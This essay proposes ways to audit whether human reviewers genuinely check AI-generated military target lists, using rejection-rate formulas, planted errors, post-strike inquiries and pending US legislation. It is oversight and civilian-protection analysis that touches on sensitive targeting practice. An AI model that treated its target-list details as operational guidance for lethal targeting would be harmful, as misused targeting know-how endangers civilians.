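Some sham reviews are easy to detect from the reasons officers record for approving targets. An auditor could remove the names from ten recorded reasons and ask another officer to match each one to its folder. The officer could match "Lorries unload here at night, last seen on Tuesday" to one warehouse, but "Activity consistent with military use" would fit all ten folders, so it probably wasn't the real reason for approving any of them.

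The power to refuse is harder to judge because the evidence lies outside the folder. The auditor would have to find the officers who rejected the most entries and check whether they were still reviewing targets three months later. The auditor would also have to trace what happened to the rejected entries. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong entries, and staff resubmit every rejected entry to a second reviewer, 75 percent of the wrong entries get through. A third attempt raises that to 87.5 percent. Each reviewer's record would still show a catch rate of one half, so the log has to track each entry across reviewers.

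### Why the rejection rate is not enough

The rejection rate, the share of entries that reviewers turn down, is the figure a spokesman would find easiest to publish. Let *e* be the share of entries that are wrong before review, *s* the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right entries that they reject by mistake. Then

rejection rate = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

and

error rate among approved entries = *e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

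Take a list of 1,000 entries, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the wrong entries and mistakenly reject 2 percent of the right ones turn down 50 + 18 = 68 entries, or 6.8 percent. Of the 932 they approve, 50 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 10 percent to about 5.4. Other reviewers could reject 68 entries with quite different results:

| How reviewers choose the 68 | Wrong entries rejected | Right entries rejected | Error rate among the 932 approved |
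|---|---|---|---|
| They make no mistaken rejections | 68 | 0 | 3.4% |
| They catch half the wrong entries, as above | 50 | 18 | 5.4% |
| They pick at random | about 7 | about 61 | 10% |
| They reject sound targets with untidy paperwork | 0 | 68 | 10.7% |

A rejection rate of 6.8 percent could therefore come from good review, useless review or review that makes the list slightly worse. Review improves the list only if *s* is larger than *f*, and neither number can be calculated from the rejection rate alone.

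Changes in the rejection rate over time are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 6.8 percent to 3 percent, the software may have improved, so that only 2 percent of entries are wrong and equally careful reviewers have less to reject. About 1 percent of the approved entries would then be wrong. Or the list may be as bad as before and the reviewers may be tired, catching only 12 percent of the wrong entries, which would leave about 9 percent of the approved entries wrong. A commander who saw only the rejection rate could mistake the second case for the first.

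A rate of zero over thousands of entries is more informative. Unless the list was flawless, the review was nominal.

### Planting errors

To measure *s*, somebody has to know which entries are wrong. An auditor can place known wrong entries, called seeded errors, in a list and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports test their screeners in a similar way. Their X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener notices.

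A few seeded errors are enough to expose a sham review. Reviewers who catch half of all errors would miss all ten seeded errors only about once in a thousand tries, so a team that misses all ten is almost certainly catching fewer than half. Measuring good reviewers precisely takes many more. If a team catches 10 of 20, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 28 to 72 percent. If it catches 50 of 100, the interval still runs from 40 to 60 percent.

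The kind of error an auditor plants matters more than the number. Reviewers will catch an obvious one, such as coordinates in a lake, so a useful test needs errors like the entry for the school at Minab, which was consistent but old and wrong. The force's own archive is probably the best source of these. If analysts corrected a record last year because a barracks had become a clinic, the auditor can give reviewers the folder as it stood before the correction and see whether they look for newer evidence.

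Easy test errors can badly mislead a force, because *s* also helps to estimate how many wrong entries were on the list to begin with. Rearranging the first formula, with *r* as the rejection rate, gives

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With the example's figures, this is 4.8 / 48, or 10 percent, which is correct. But suppose the planted errors were so obvious that reviewers caught 80 percent of them, while catching only half of the real ones. The force would calculate that 6.2 percent of the original list and 1.3 percent of the approved entries were wrong. The true figure for the approved entries is 5.4 percent, about four times as high.

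To measure *f*, the auditor also has to plant some entries that independent evidence has confirmed as correct. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Some rejections that look mistaken are sensible. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser advises on whether it should. A policy adviser who refuses a lawful target because the strike would split a coalition has done the job well, but a crude audit would count the refusal towards *f*. The log therefore has to record the reason for each rejection.

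Planting errors in a real target list is dangerous because a reviewer who misses one approves an attack on a place the auditor knows is civilian. The system would have to block every planted entry from reaching a weapon, and a failure could kill people. Exercises avoid this danger, but officers who know they are in an exercise may read more carefully than they would after weeks of war. A reasonable compromise would be to mix old folders into analysts' work well before validation, and to test lawyers and commanders in exercises. The planted errors should also be rare, or reviewers will start to look for traps.

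### What can be learned after a strike

The alternative to planting errors is to find out later which real entries were wrong. A secondary explosion may confirm that a warehouse held rockets, and troops who take the town may be able to search what is left of the building. Often, though, the attack destroys the evidence. It may be impossible to establish whether a dead man belonged to an armed group, and if investigators check by looking him up on the target list, the list will always appear to be right.

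Inquiries also tend to begin with a report of civilian deaths, so they miss the mistakes that nobody reports. In the example, 50 of the 932 approved entries were wrong. If one mistaken strike in five leads to an inquiry, the force will learn of ten and may believe its error rate is 1.1 percent. It will learn even less about the 68 rejected entries, because there was no strike to investigate. It could stop watching those sites and never discover which were real military targets.

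The auditor can gather some of this evidence before the attack. The auditor picks 30 approved and 30 rejected entries at random and gives a separate team a week to investigate them, using new images, local sources and agencies that did not contribute to the target folders. This method only suits targets that can wait, and samples of 30 give a rough answer. But it covers rejections as well as approvals, and the force can discover mistakes before anyone is killed.

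### What armed forces test and publish

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, calls for testing military AI more widely. Neither specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

In the best-known accuracy test of Maven, an early trial, the software identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). These figures are old, and today's software is surely better. They also don't show how accurate analysts are when they check the software's answers, which is what matters for a target list. If the software and the analysts made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them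 would have been right about 94 percent of the time. An analyst checking the software could therefore have scored as high as 94 percent by always knowing which answer to believe, but would have scored only 60 percent by always deferring to the software. Only a test of analysts and software together could show which score is closer to their actual performance.

The reported sample check of Israel's Lavender system also tested only the software, so it could not show whether an officer with 20 seconds to check a name would notice if it was wrong.

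Most of what governments publish is about speed and use, which doesn't show how well people review targets, or whether they review them at all. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon AI chief's written testimony to a House committee in May, reports four times as many Maven users, an eightfold rise in the data its AI consumes each day, and a fall from weeks to hours in the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East. In a sworn court statement in June, quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief described Maven's part in striking "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". British forces tested a prototype called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, about four months after awarding the contract. Human Rights Watch recounts that officials presented it as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. Small Wars Journal (2026) repeats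 a New Yorker report that a Maven user needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments, which began in 2025, came closer to a test of people working with software. Officers and programs proposed ways to deal with simulated battle problems, and the Air Force publicised how quickly they produced options, how many they produced and how many would have worked. The count of workable options measures the quality of the proposals, but not whether a reviewer can spot a bad one among many that look good. The experiment with West Point cadets did test that ability, but on students looking at pictures of aircraft.

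The records that could be used to test working reviewers are decision logs and inquiries after strikes. An inquiry like the one into Minab can examine reviewers closely, but only when they are already known to have failed. It can show how one error got through, but not how many others the same reviewers stopped.

### Proposals in Congress

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses at the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

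Several bills would put some form of human oversight into law. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes one in the House. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a campaign letter to the two armed services committees, gives the main reason for legislating, which is that the Pentagon has left its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined and can rewrite its directive without a vote in Congress. But if a law required human judgment without requiring any measurement of it, an auditor would still have difficulty telling whether review is real.

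The most relevant text for measurement is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Adam Schiff. It would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough to review compliance after an attack. With such records, an auditor could check the time, sources and verdict for each entry. Under the bill, testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject recommendations, while tests of the software against realistic opponents and with civilians present are compulsory. The bill covers only weapon systems, so like the Pentagon's directive it may not reach separate targeting software.

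Other Senate bills would measure different things, as Just Security's comparison shows:

- Elissa Slotkin's would let the defence secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people. Maven would have failed this test in the early tank trials. Like those trials, the test would not cover people and software working together.
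- Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. This would not help with a wrong entry that the software scores confidently.
- Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.
- A bill by Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study when AI improves people's performance and when it degrades it, including whether they keep their skills. This is the only one of the six Senate bills that would follow the reviewers themselves over time.

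The annual defence bill now includes parts of these proposals. The Senate's version would require training in how to question and override AI outputs, tests under realistic conditions, and a central collection of failure reports. The House's version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. Congress usually passes a compromise between the two in December or January.

Incident reports are worth collecting, but someone has to recognise an incident before it can be reported. Just Security notes that few of the bills specifically require reports of civilian harm, or of failures caused by people relying too much on software. At Minab, as far as anyone has reported, the missile hit the building that the force had aimed at, so an engineer asked to list malfunctions might have had nothing to report. A better rule would require a report whenever evidence emerges that an approved entry was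 wrong, even if nothing malfunctioned, and whether or not the force had already attacked it.

Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted safeguards. It also calls for common practices on testing, auditing and review after operations, and for systems that stay within the "cognitive capacities of users". The ICRC has asked states to keep requirements for realistic testing and traceability in the Geneva text. The limit based on users' capacities would be the most useful of these ideas for target lists, because a force could measure it. Reviewers would work through the same mix of folders at five, ten and twenty an hour, and an auditor would record the pace at which they began to miss errors planted in the folders.

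### Secrecy, cost and speed

Armed forces can't publish their target folders, and even an overall catch rate could be sensitive. If an enemy learned that reviewers miss most errors in old records of buildings, it would know where deception was likely to work. This is a good reason to withhold the breakdown by type of error from the public, but hardly from legislators with security clearance. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that senior members overseeing the Pentagon had not learned how it was using AI in the Iran war. Rob Wittman, a Republican member of the armed services committee, said he was confident that there was a human in the loop. He may well be right, but having a human in the loop doesn't ensure that errors are caught.

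*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Legislators would learn more by asking how many known errors officials planted in target lists last year, and how many of them reviewers caught, than by asking whether a human approves each strike. Officials would also have to disclose if they had never planted any.

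The staff time required depends mostly on how long it takes to create a convincing error. If each one takes an analyst a day, 20 a month would occupy about one full-time analyst, and reviewers would spend ten hours a month on them at half an hour each. That is very little work for a campaign that strikes 340 targets a day. Investigating random entries in depth takes far more time, and a force short of analysts would have to take some off other work to do it.

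The more serious objection is that careful review slows operations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against an opponent like China, given the pace and scale of such a war. Summers agrees that today's model of oversight can't work at machine speed, but concludes that allied governments should redesign it and use the same technology to improve it. Measuring review takes almost no time during operations, since software can keep the log and most of the planted errors can go into peacetime exercises. The measurements might even give commanders good grounds to go faster, if reviewers caught as many errors at twenty entries an hour as at five.

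Review stops some mistaken attacks but also blocks some sound ones, and the formulas can be used to estimate both. On the list with 100 wrong entries in 1,000, reviewers stopped 50 mistaken attacks and gave up 18 sound ones. If better software cut the wrong entries to 10, the same reviewers would stop 5 mistaken attacks and give up about 20 sound ones. Some commanders would then want to drop the review. They would have a case for missile launchers that may fire within the hour, but a much weaker one for a warehouse, because a wrongly rejected warehouse can go back on the list the next day with better evidence.
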